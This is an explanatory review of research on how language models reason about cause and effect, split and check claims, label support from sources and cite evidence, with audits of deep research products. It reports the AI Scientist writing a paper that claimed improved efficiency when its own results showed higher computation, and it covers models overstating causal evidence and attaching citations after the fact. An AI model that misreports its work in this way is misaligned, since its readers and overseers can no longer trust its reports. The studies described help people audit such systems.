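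The prompt defined a causal chain, then told the model to "unfold all possible causal chains" between the two events, with one noun phrase for each step. The models received no examples or documents, so everything they wrote came from training. The nine models included GPT-4o, several open models such as Llama 3 70B, and three reasoning models (o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek R1), which work through a problem before they answer. Together, the nine produced 16,230 chains containing 83,688 links. For the pairs from X, o1 wrote about nine chains per pair on average and Mistral Nemo about four, so the number of chains a reader sees depends heavily on the model.

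The prompt presupposed that a causal route existed. Allein and colleagues therefore asked each model "Does A cause B?" for every link it had generated, allowing only yes or no as an answer. The answer was yes for most links. This shows consistency, but a model that had learned a false link in training would generate that link and then answer yes when asked about it.

The researchers then reversed each link and asked whether B causes A. The models still answered yes about half the time. Some of those answers are defensible, because damaged forests can pollute rivers and polluted air can damage forests. The climate also has feedback loops, such as melting ice that exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more heat and melt more ice. The 50 percent figure is therefore not an error rate, although it would be surprising if half the links really worked in both directions.

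A third test changed only the grammar of the question. "Does A cause B?" and "Is B caused by A?" mean the same thing, so the answers should match. The two measures of disagreement, where 0 means identical answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 for links in their original order and from 0.25 to 0.51 for reversed links.

Allein and colleagues concluded that the models rely mainly on familiar patterns of wording, such as a cause that comes before its effect in a sentence. The rise in disagreement for reversed links fits that explanation, since a model that had reliably learned the relation should be able to give the same answer regardless of the grammar. Disagreement could also rise if the question is ambiguous and the model has no consistent answer to it. The researchers ran each question only once, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the mismatches. The results are good evidence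 that a model's "yes" to an unfamiliar link is unstable, but they don't establish how much causal knowledge underlies the stable answers to familiar links.

Human judges rated the chains more favourably. Ten master's and doctoral students from a communication faculty assessed 36 chains by o1, with four judging each chain. A majority of a chain's judges found that every step caused the next in 27 chains, and that the chain was logically coherent in 24. But the judges agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.084 for the causal steps and 0.035 for coherence (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

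People and models also agreed no more often than chance would predict. For each of 18 cause-effect pairs, the researchers had selected one chain that the models tended to accept and one that they tended to reject. People and models disagreed on half the chains. All four people accepted a chain that ran from climate change through ocean acidification and dying shellfish to species at risk of extinction, while most of the models rejected it. The models' verdicts applied a stricter standard, because they counted a chain as broken if any link also seemed causal in reverse.

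None of the assessments drew on climate research. The students knew about argumentation, and they judged whether each step seemed to cause the next. The previous section showed that a good story can sway this sort of judgement. A chain can also mislead even when each link holds on its own. Allein and colleagues give the example of a chain in which cold narrows blood vessels, which raises blood pressure, which leads to stroke and death. Cold does narrow blood vessels, but it rarely raises blood pressure enough to cause death.

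### Policies with measured effects

A better test of a causal link is to ask a model about a policy whose effect researchers have already measured. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collects 40 such cases from peer-reviewed economics and social science. It classes 13 as obvious, such as a public health-insurance expansion in Colombia, 21 as counter-intuitive, and 6 as ambiguous. In a well-known counter-intuitive case, fines for late pickup at Israeli daycare centres led more parents to come late. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra time.

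Four models answered questions about all 40 cases under five different prompts, ten times each, for 8,000 answers in all. In 26 cases, the model had to say whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same if the policy had never existed. The other 14 cases used a yes-or-no question. Models got 98.7 percent of these right, but the correct answer was "no" in all 14, so a program that always said "no" would have scored 100 percent. Accuracy on the three-way questions, which are more informative, was 69.3 percent.

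The models did about equally well on obvious cases, at 68.2 percent, and counter-intuitive ones, at 69 percent. When He asked them to reason step by step, listing causal channels and confounding factors before answering, accuracy rose more on obvious cases. Compared with a plain question, the gain was 26.7 percentage points on obvious cases and 13.8 points, from 70 to 83.8 percent, on counter-intuitive ones.

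He calls this a paradox and argues that the reasoning starts from an intuition, which later steps only partly correct. He may be right, but step-by-step reasoning helped considerably in both groups, and the three-way comparison uses only 13 obvious and 8 counter-intuitive cases. The form of the question could also explain the result. It asks about a world without the policy, so a model that knows the fines increased lateness has to answer "decrease". A model that mistakenly describes the policy's actual effect will get even an obvious case backwards, and writing out the steps would help it avoid this mistake. When the right answer was "increase", 72 percent of the wrong answers were "decrease", which fits either explanation.

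Taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive three-way questions only from 69 to 71.9 percent, because models tended to repeat the same mistake. A labelling system that assigns high confidence to a link because the model gave it ten times could therefore assign high confidence to a false link. Models were no more accurate on famous studies than on obscure ones. The paper on daycare fines is among the most cited in behavioural economics, yet the models answered that case correctly only 39 percent of the time. Telling the models that some analysts saw no effect cut their accuracy on all the three-way questions from 72 to 34.2 percent.

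Results varied greatly between models. GPT-5.2 answered 94.5 percent of the counter-intuitive three-way questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 43.2 percent, so not all language models share the weakness. But all 40 studies were prominent enough that they were probably in the training data. A high score may show that a model can recall a published result and apply it properly, which is valuable but easier than predicting the effect of a new policy.

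*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger collection of 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Given a description of the setting, a model predicts whether the study reported a positive effect, a negative effect, no significant effect or a mixture. The best of 19 models reached about 84 percent accuracy on a sample of these questions. Across all the models and tasks, however, accuracy was only 19.16 percent when the study had found no significant effect, compared with 77.58 percent for positive effects.

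That weakness is serious for consequence analysis, because a prompt such as "what happens next?" encourages the model to propose a causal link when the right answer will often be that nothing much happens. In the congestion charge example, better school attendance might have no measurable effect on adult earnings, and a model with this tendency would be unlikely to say so.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when a finding from one setting applies to another. They gave each model a real result, such as the effect of a subsidy on insurance take-up in a Chinese field experiment, and asked about a comparable relation elsewhere. When the two studies had found different effects, seeing the related finding lowered the models' average accuracy from 55.81 to 44.27 percent. When the studies agreed, it raised accuracy from 83.32 to 87.74 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better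 than average on the conflicting pairs, at 80.6 percent.

The bus-fare inference in the first section is a transfer of this kind. A model may give too much weight to a finding it has just read, even when the study is excellent.

Errors can also lean in one direction. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,056 of the same findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. All 20 models tested did worse on these questions than on the others. Seventeen were more accurate when the published result matched what an interventionist would expect, and the average gap across all 20 was 10.5 percentage points in that direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way. More of the published results favoured the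 interventionist side, so some of the gap could come from models following the pattern of the literature. An official reading a single analysis could not notice either tendency.

### Predictions compared with new data

Few studies from 2026 compare models' predictions with data, as opposed to testing recall of published studies. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) compares predicted treatment effects with 7,207 registered clinical trials. It also replaces the real treatment in the trial description with an unrelated drug, such as an allergy tablet in a trial for heart disease or diabetes. A model that knew only how such trials usually turn out would predict the same benefit as before. The predicted effect shrank, so the models took some account of the drug. Larger models showed more skill, while the skill of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B was at the limit of what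 the test could detect. Llama showed only marginal skill on trials whose results appeared too late for it to have learned them.

*No Note Is an Island* (2026) comes closer to policy analysis. It examines five policy changes affecting a crowdsourced fact-checking system on the Chinese platform Weibo, and uses earlier data to estimate what activity would have been without them. Models and twelve human forecasters predicted whether activity would rise, fall or stay within 20 percent of that estimate, in the first two weeks and in days 29 to 90. Each prediction therefore has a time horizon and a measured result. But the 40 questions all concern the same five events, so they provide much less independent evidence than 40 unrelated questions would.

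A model with access to data could also try to test its own links. In *CausalVerify* (2026), nine models wrote and ran complete causal analyses, and recovered the benchmark's reference estimate in 15 percent of eligible runs. When the researchers supplied the correct study design, the figure rose to 51.5 percent. Models helped construct the reference designs, so the reference estimates are open to dispute, but a statistical analysis run by a model isn't enough to count a link as tested. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026) warns against using language models to estimate the size of causal effects in real clinical decisions.

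In *CauScientist* (2026), the language model only proposes causal links, and a separate statistical check rejects those that the data do not support. On a benchmark with eight variables, the system quickly found a nearly correct graph. The model then kept proposing plausible links that the data did not support, and the check rejected them.

All of these tests deal with single effects or small sets of variables. Published studies that check each link of a long generated chain against measured outcomes are hard to find, partly because some links take so long to test. A city could compare the first links of the congestion charge chain with data from its traffic counters and air monitors within a year, but it would need decades of records on the same children to test the link from school attendance to adult earnings.

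## Matching a claim to a source and naming the kind of support

A city considering a congestion charge cannot wait decades for its own data, so most causal links in a consequence analysis have to rest on studies of earlier policies elsewhere. Labelling such a link as retrieved evidence requires splitting the text into single claims, searching for passages relevant to each one, judging whether each passage supports the claim, and recording the claim and the passage together. Software can do all of this, using an approach called "decompose-then-verify". Researchers developed it mainly to check simple facts, and every step is harder with causal claims.

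### Splitting a sentence without losing its meaning

Suppose an analysis contains the sentence "Asthma attacks fell among children who live beside main roads because the charge reduced traffic." A program that breaks it into the shortest possible statements might produce this list:

- Asthma attacks fell among children.
- Some children live beside main roads.
- The charge reduced traffic.

The first statement now covers all children, and nothing on the list connects the traffic to the asthma. All three statements could still be true if a new inhaler had caused the improvement. Adding "the fall in traffic is linked to the fall in asthma attacks" would restore the connection but wouldn't specify which fall led to the other.

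One of the prompts in *CLATTER* (2025) tells a model to count a claim as supported if the document supports all of its components. This rule catches a false component, but not one that was lost when the claim was split. Splitting can also produce nonsense. An example in the paper breaks "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five facts, including "the doors are paint".

Keeping the sentence whole also has a drawback. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a statement that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Shortening this to "France has a population of 64.5 million" loses the year and the exclusion. But if the full sentence is treated as one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim false even when the population figure is right. The paper's system stores a main statement, made up of a subject, a relation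 and an object, and attaches conditions such as time, place or cause as separate qualifiers. The model that checks the claim then marks which part is wrong.

In this format, the asthma sentence could become two causal links, "the charge reduced traffic" and "less traffic reduced asthma attacks". The second would carry the qualifier "among children who live beside main roads". Liu and colleagues tested the format on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, and its accuracy scores correlated with those of human annotators at about 0.9. With the main model they used, its average error was 0.082, slightly lower than the 0.085 for plain three-part statements. Biographies are mostly about dates, places and jobs, so the test provides little evidence about how well the format handles causal claims.

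Some causes act only in combination, which makes it even riskier to split a claim into separate links. *ClimateCause* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) annotates causal claims in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In one claim, the IPCC attributes the loss of nearly half of coastal wetlands to the "combined effects" of local human pressures, sea level rise, warming and extreme climate events. Four separate links would suggest that each cause was enough on its own, so the annotators recorded all four but marked them as a combination.

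Other researchers try to control the splitting through instructions. A prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) requires each claim to be understandable by itself while keeping its relationships to the others. In the method from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), the splitter puts brackets around words it has inferred from the context, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The same notation would help in a consequence analysis. If the splitter wrote "asthma attacks fell [because of the charge]", the reader would know to check whether the original text attributed the fall to the charge.

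### Searching for passages and judging them

Once the claims are separate, software turns each one into a search query. Liu and colleagues joined the main statement and its qualifiers into a single line and used it to retrieve the ten most relevant passages from the Wikipedia article about the person the claim described.

Many search systems rank passages by similarity to the query, which is a poor guide to whether a passage supports the claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that a study showing that a treatment works and a study refuting it can both match the same query, because they mention the same treatment and symptom. A person or a second model therefore has to read each passage and decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The record should include the passages that contradict the claim. Otherwise a program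 could find nine studies in which a charge had no effect on asthma and one in which it did, and cite only that one.

### Why "supported" is too coarse

A passage can support a claim in several ways. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) asked four commercial AI systems for the quarterly revenue of a fictional company, using a report that gave total revenue as $847.2 million. One system repeated the figure, and another quoted it with the words around it. A third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumes the user meant total revenue. A checker that labels claims only as supported or unsupported would mark all four answers as supported.

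The differences matter more when the question requires judgement. A system asked whether the company is doing well has to set a standard for doing well, select figures and phrases from the report, and draw a conclusion from them that the report may not contain.

Sarkar and colleagues propose replacing the two labels with a set of support relations, which could include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on an extra assumption. They illustrate some of these with the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". A system is quoting if it answers "the mat" when asked what the cat sat on. It is making a deduction if it answers yes when asked whether the cat is able to sit. If it answers yes when asked whether an animal sat on the mat, it is also assuming that a cat is an animal.

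The taxonomy is called "reader-centred" because it should include only relations that are useful to readers. Trained annotators should be able to tell each relation from the others, and the difference should affect what someone does with the claim. One starting point is the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from its grounds and from the warrant, the principle that connects the two. In the bus-fare example from the first section, the study and the passenger records are the grounds, and the warrant is the assumption that both cities respond in the same way.

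The proposal is a short workshop paper without a finished taxonomy or a study of readers. Sarkar and colleagues also note that almost any inference can be described as resting on some unstated premise, which could make the proposal impractical. If annotators listed every such premise, even the cat example would need a long record. For causal claims, a workable limit would be to list an assumption only when a reasonable reader might reject it and doing so would change the conclusion.

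### GenProve: naming the relation while writing

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to name the support relation as it writes. After each sentence of its answer, the model adds one or more triples, each consisting of a document number, a sentence number and a relation. The triple (0, 1, Quotation) means that the answer copies the second sentence of the first document, since the numbering starts at zero. There are three relations:

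- **Quotation** means that the answer copies the source's wording, with minor grammatical changes at most.
- **Compression** means that the answer condenses one or more source sentences and keeps the key information.
- **Inference** means that the answer states something that the sources imply but do not say.

The labels come from *TROVE* (2025), which had a fourth, "Others", for cases such as contradiction and negation. Wei and colleagues dropped it because it was rare and too vague to train on. Their model therefore has no label for a source that contradicts a sentence. It also has no label for speculation, because the prompt requires every factual sentence to have support.

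Two of the definitions need care when the claim is causal. In their guide for annotators, Wei and colleagues accept "The dam releases water because of heavy rain" as a compression of a longer passage in which continuous rain raises the water level and forces the release. The short version is fair, but it leaves out the middle step of the causal chain, the rising water level. A reader needs that step to predict what the same rain would do to a nearly empty reservoir.

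The inference label can include "reasonable commonsense inference", so it covers both a sum worked out from two cited figures and a sensible guess about how people will behave. In the label record, the guess would count as an inference only if the writer stated the assumption behind it.

#### The ReFInE dataset

To train and test the model, Wei and colleagues built a dataset called ReFInE from an existing collection of questions, source documents and long answers. They first split the answers and documents into numbered sentences. GPT-4o then proposed triples for each answer sentence, and three annotators removed or corrected answers that were incomplete, off-topic or badly formatted. Finally, they put the answers back together, and three experts checked whether the cited passages fully supported each sentence and whether the relation was right, revising or discarding anything that failed.

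The ReFInE dataset contains 22,138 links, an average of 7.64 per answer, which implies about 2,900 answers. About 59 percent of the labels are Quotation, 25 percent Inference and 16 percent Compression. Every answer was written from documents that contain the necessary information. A consequence analysis often has to go beyond its documents, so ReFInE covers the easier part of the task.

#### Training and reward

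Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the reference answers and their triples. The second stage used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

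The score is a weighted sum of two rewards. For the first, the software pairs each generated sentence with the most similar sentence in the reference answer and measures how much of the wording they share. Sentences with no close match earn nothing. For the second, it pairs each reference sentence with the closest generated sentence and compares their triples using F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of the model's triples that are correct) and recall (the share of the reference triples that it found):

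F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A triple matches only if the document, the sentence and the relation are all the same. If the reference has two triples and the model gives three, one of which matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. Neither reward directly measures whether the source supports the generated sentence, so a model that cited a different but equally good passage would get no credit.

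Most of the improvement in the triples seems to come from the first stage. F1 rose from 32.53 out of 100 for the original Qwen3-8B to 50.48 after the first stage, and to 51.21 after the second, which used reinforcement learning. The second stage did raise the overall grade that a language model gave the answers, from 2.62 to 3.14 out of 5. When Wei and colleagues used only the wording reward, F1 fell to 24.67. When they used only the triple reward, F1 rose to 60.32 but the answers became much less like the reference text, so training for better labels can evidently make the prose worse, and vice versa.

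#### Results by relation

GenProve beat all 14 models in the comparison, including several that were far larger. These are F1 scores for some of them:

| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 65.3 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.8 | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

The comparison favours GenProve, which had trained on thousands of examples in the same format, and newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But every model did far better on Quotation than on the other two relations. When the evaluators checked only whether GenProve had cited the right documents, its F1 was 92.43, so finding the right document is evidently much easier than finding the sentence and naming the relation.

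Wei and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with Inference, but the F1 scores do not fully support this, since GenProve did slightly worse on Compression, the rarest label in the training data. Inference did score lowest when a language model graded the triples from 0 to 5. GenProve received 4.43 for Quotation, 2.45 for Compression and 1.40 for Inference, and no other model scored above 0.79 on Inference. These grades closely matched human ratings when averaged for each model, but that does not show that the grader was right about individual sentences.

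Inference is difficult partly because a conclusion may share few words with its premises, which may be in different documents. Even a simple text search can find a copied sentence, since it shares its words with the source. More than one set of premises can also lead to the same conclusion, but the scoring accepts only the set in the reference answer.

Some of the apparent errors may also be disagreements about which label fits. In the paper's example, an answer about the English Reformation says that personal motives and political ambitions both contributed, and its label is Inference. The source says that the two "jointly shaped religious reform", so Compression would be at least as good a label. The low scores therefore don't prove that the models cannot reason from evidence, but they do mean that a reader should check a model's "Inference" label before relying on it.

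### What a causal claim needs from its source

A link can have the correct passage and the correct relation and still mislead, because the relation describes how the answer uses the source, not the method behind the source's finding. A model might accurately quote a report that children near busy roads miss more school. But families near busy roads may also be poorer, and poverty could cause the absences. Poverty would then be a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests language models on such statistical pitfalls, takes its title from the standard example, in which ice cream sales and drownings both rise because of hot weather.

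The label record should therefore include the design of the cited study. A rough scale, from the strongest support for causation to the weakest, is as follows:

| Study design | How far it supports a causal claim |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Chance decides who is exposed to the cause, so a difference in outcomes is probably an effect of it |
| Natural experiment | An outside event or rule decides who is exposed; the claim holds if the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way |
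| Observational study with adjustments | Researchers allow for the differences they measured, but others may remain |
| Simple correlation | Two things vary together, and either could cause the other or neither |
| Single case or expert opinion | An effect is possible, but there is no comparison to test it |

The scale is only a starting point, since a careful observational study can be more informative than a badly run experiment. Researchers can also estimate how easily a confounder could explain an observational result. A common measure, the E-value, is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the cause and the outcome to fully explain the result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). If children near busy roads were twice as likely to have asthma, the E-value would be 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A confounder that made both living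 there and having asthma 3.4 times as likely could account for the whole difference, but a weaker one could not. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) examines how well four language models do such checks, using published studies on subjects such as smoking and back pain.

The wording of a study's conclusion is a poor guide to its design. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) reports that a language-processing program found causal claims, with wording such as "increase" or "lead to", in 31 percent of 81,132 conclusions from research abstracts. One causal sentence was enough for a conclusion to count, and some of the claims may have been justified. Still, labelling software should take the design from the methods section, because software that relied on the verbs would often label an observational finding as proof of an effect.

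#### Models under pressure to be helpful

Language models can themselves overstate the evidence for a causal claim. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six scenarios about companies that had adopted generative AI. In each, the data showed a correlation but had a flaw, such as a missing control group, that ruled out a causal conclusion. The models expressed suitable caution in 92 to 100 percent of answers when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in only 7 to 18 percent when it called for practical advice. Of the answers to prompts that asked for a recommendation or a justification for one, only 1 in 200 was cautious.

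The models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, could still spot the problem. When Okumura asked them to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", they became cautious again in 71 to 100 percent of cases. The scenarios all concern one topic and test advice rather than summaries of studies, so the figures do not measure how often a model's summary overstates a finding. But a consequence analysis is usually a form of advice. Asking a separate question about causation for each cited study after the model has finished writing would take little extra work.

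#### Population and size

A sound causal study may still cover different people from those the claim is about. If a capital with a dense underground network introduces a charge on driving, its drivers have an alternative that drivers in a small city may not have. Before applying the result to a new place, the writer has to explain why the conditions that produced it would also hold there. Models need help with this because, in the tests described earlier, they often gave too much weight to a finding from another setting.

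The sizes of the cause and the effect also have to match those in the source. Suppose a study found that asthma attacks fell by 10 percent after traffic fell by 30 percent. It would not directly support a claim about a 3 percent fall in traffic, since pollution might have to drop below some level before children benefit. It also would not support a claim that attacks will "fall sharply" if readers take that to mean by half. When the population or either size differs, the claim about the new city is an inference, like the bus-fare estimate.

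### Reading causal structure in climate reports

To match a causal link to a report, a program also has to identify the causal claims the report makes. Allein and colleagues chose 75 statements from the IPCC report and found causal claims in 63 of them, which together contained 874 separate cause-effect relations. Many are easy to miss. For instance, the phrase "anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions" contains the claim that humans cause emissions.

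The work was hard even for two annotators with a background in linguistics and argumentation, who began by labelling the same 11 statements. They agreed perfectly on whether each statement contained a causal claim, but their agreement on which words signalled the claim was slightly worse than chance. Much of the disagreement came from unfamiliar abbreviations and vague instructions, and each annotator usually accepted the other's answer after an explanation. One annotator then labelled the remaining statements, and the other corrected the labels.

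Allein and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, could classify a cause and its effect as changing in the same direction or in opposite directions. Its average F1 score was 0.87 out of 1, but two-thirds of the pairs had the same answer, which makes a high score easier to get. Giving the model the original statement did not improve its performance.

The model did much worse at identifying which events belonged to a causal chain, defined as at least three connected events. Its average F1 was 0.66 when the prompt supplied the complete causal graph and 0.45 when it supplied only the text and a list of events. A program that answered "yes" for every event would have scored 0.37. For 37 of the 45 statements without a chain, the model named just one or two events as members of a chain under at least one version of the prompt. Allein and colleagues think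 the abstract definition in the prompt may have contributed, and they warn against drawing general conclusions from a small dataset on a single topic. The result is still a reason to have someone check any chain a model identifies in a report, even when it reads each link correctly.

The IPCC's own confidence labels can also be hard to match to individual causal claims. In one statement, the IPCC projects that heavy rain and flooding will intensify at 1.5°C of warming, with high confidence for most regions in Africa and Asia but medium confidence for Europe. A program that extracts this causal link has to keep each rating with its region. Allein and colleagues note that when a statement has only one rating, it is unclear whether the rating applies to every causal relation in the statement.

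### Links to claims or logs of actions

Developers already log what AI systems do, which is a simpler way to record where their output came from. Logging is common for deep research agents, which search, read and write long cited reports with little human direction. A log might list the agent's searches, the pages it opened and the code it ran.

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a common format for recording how information was produced. It describes entities, such as a document or a dataset; activities, such as a search; and agents, the people or programs responsible. A PROV record could show that a program ran a search, opened a study of congestion charging and generated a report. It would not normally show which sentence of the report the study supports, or whether the study supports any of them.

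Rasheed and colleagues argue that this is the information readers need most. Their main example is the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them. In one project, it was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Accuracy improved, but the new method used 23 percent more computation and took 18 percent longer. Its paper still claimed improved efficiency. The log recorded what had run, but independent evaluators had to go through code and results for hours to discover that the evidence contradicted the claim.

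The alternative that Rasheed and colleagues propose is a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each connection has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting connection also has a strength between 0 and 1. They suggest four measures for a finished report:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source.
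- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations in which the source really does support the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

In the paper's illustration, only one of a report's three claims has a complete path to a source, so coverage is 0.33. One of its four citations supports the claim attached to it, so soundness is 0.25. Coverage and soundness have to be measured separately because a program could achieve full coverage by attaching some source to every claim. Contradiction transparency is the hardest to calculate in practice, because someone first has to find all the conflicts the report should have mentioned.

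Rasheed and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that better models will not make the graph unnecessary, because a reader still has to know which source supports a claim, even when the claim is correct. This is convincing, particularly for an official who must defend a decision. Others object that graphs are expensive and slow to check. Rasheed and colleagues reply that checking a link takes milliseconds, while finding an error later can take as long as the original research. That may be true, but the paper argues for a position and does not test the proposal with readers, so it does not show how much time the graph would save.

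A developer can also combine logs and links. Rasheed and colleagues regard PROV as a foundation for their graph, and a developer could store each claim as its own entity. A reader can use the log to confirm that the agent opened a document before citing it, which a link alone cannot show. The reasoning steps in the graph need the same caution as any other text a model writes. Sarkar and colleagues note that research has found models' explanations of their own reasoning to be unreliable. A reader can check whether a recorded step from a study to a claim is valid, but the record cannot prove that the model took that step.

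## Checking the evidence label: does the source support the claim, and did it produce it

Suppose that, in the analysis of the congestion charge, the model writes "Asthma attacks fell by 10 percent after another city introduced a charge", labels the claim retrieved evidence and cites a study. The label can be wrong in two ways. The study may not report a 10 percent fall, in which case the claim lacks citation support. Or the study may report that fall, but the model produced the figure from its training and attached the study afterwards, which researchers call post-rationalisation. The claim then has citation support, but the citation lacks faithfulness.

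A reader who opens the study can see if it doesn't support the claim. Post-rationalisation is much harder to notice, because the passage is there and does support the claim.

### Addresses that lead nowhere

The most basic way a source can fail to support a claim is by not existing. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned a New York lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) mention this case in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, which measures how often the web addresses in models' citations do not work.

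The researchers used answers from ten models and deep research agents to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. They used software to visit each cited address and, if it returned an error or did not connect, to look for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a dead address "stale" if the archive held a copy, since the page had once existed, and "hallucinated" if the archive held none.

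The share of hallucinated web addresses ranged from 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Including stale addresses, between 5.4 and 18.5 percent were dead. Long reports do not have to contain many invented addresses, since OpenAI's deep research agent had a hallucination rate of only 3.5 percent. In a second sample of 168,021 addresses from somewhat newer models, 4.2 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's addresses were dead, compared with 8.5 percent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have since released newer versions of all these systems.

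Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the Wayback Machine has not saved every web page. A real page that it missed would count as hallucinated once it went offline.

Dead links are easy to fix. The researchers gave three models a small program that checks addresses and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of confirmed dead links fell below 1 percent for all three models; for GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. The program only tests whether a page exists, so a working link to an irrelevant page would pass.

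### Pages that do not support the claim

Checking whether sources support a statement requires comparing the statement with their text. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this for nine public search and deep research products, with results as of 27 August 2025. The study asked each product 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

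Software split each answer into statements and set aside those that did not help answer the question, such as introductions. A language model, GPT-5 by default, then judged whether each source supported each statement. The researchers counted a statement as unsupported only if none of the sources listed with the answer backed it. This is generous, since the supporting source does not have to be the one cited beside the statement. A separate measure, citation accuracy, is the share of citations whose source supports the statement.

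| Product in August 2025 | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The figures vary widely, and some need caution. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 percent instead of 50.3. Perplexity's two figures are also hard to reconcile. Its agent averaged 0.2 citations per statement, so if 58 percent of those citations were accurate, roughly 12 percent of its statements should have had a supporting source. In the audit, only 2.5 percent of its relevant statements had one. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations were for statements that the software had excluded as irrelevant.

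The judge, GPT-5, is another source of error. Its verdicts on 100 statement-source pairs correlated with human labels at 0.62, which is moderate agreement. GPT-5 also powered the product with the best result. A second judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing, though the overlap does not prove bias.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a more recent audit by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, covers a product that far more people see, the AI Overview summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above search results. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, the team sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and collected the overviews. Google returned one for 96.4 percent of the questions.

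The overviews contained 24,060 statements, and the researchers could check only about half of them. The rest were factual claims without a citation (20.8 percent of all statements), headings or conversational text (17.8 percent), and statements left undecided because at least one cited page was unreadable and the others gave no support (10.9 percent). HallOumi, a classifier built to compare generated text with documents, found that the cited pages supported 47.1 percent of the statements it could check. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

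HallOumi was probably too strict. Human coders agreed with it on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements they found support that the classifier had missed. After correcting for such errors, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that 56.7 percent of the checkable statements had support, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 45.3 to 68.6 percent.

Overviews for high-risk questions, where a mistake could do more harm, were also more likely to have no citations (17.6 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for low-risk questions). The researchers assigned the risk levels themselves, based on the type of question, and the difference was smaller among short questions.

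### Why the audits disagree

Two audits can report very different support rates for the same answer. Suppose an answer makes ten factual statements, six of them have citations, and the cited pages support three of those six. An audit that counts only cited statements, as the Google study does, would report 50 percent support. An audit that counts all ten would report 30 percent. That figure could be higher under the definition in *DeepTRACE*, which also credits a statement if another source in the answer's list supports it.

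The result also depends on how a study handles pages it cannot read. Agnoli and colleagues left a statement undecided if its support might be on such a page. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not extract text from roughly 15 percent of addresses and excluded those sources from the calculation, so a statement supported only by one of them would count as unsupported.

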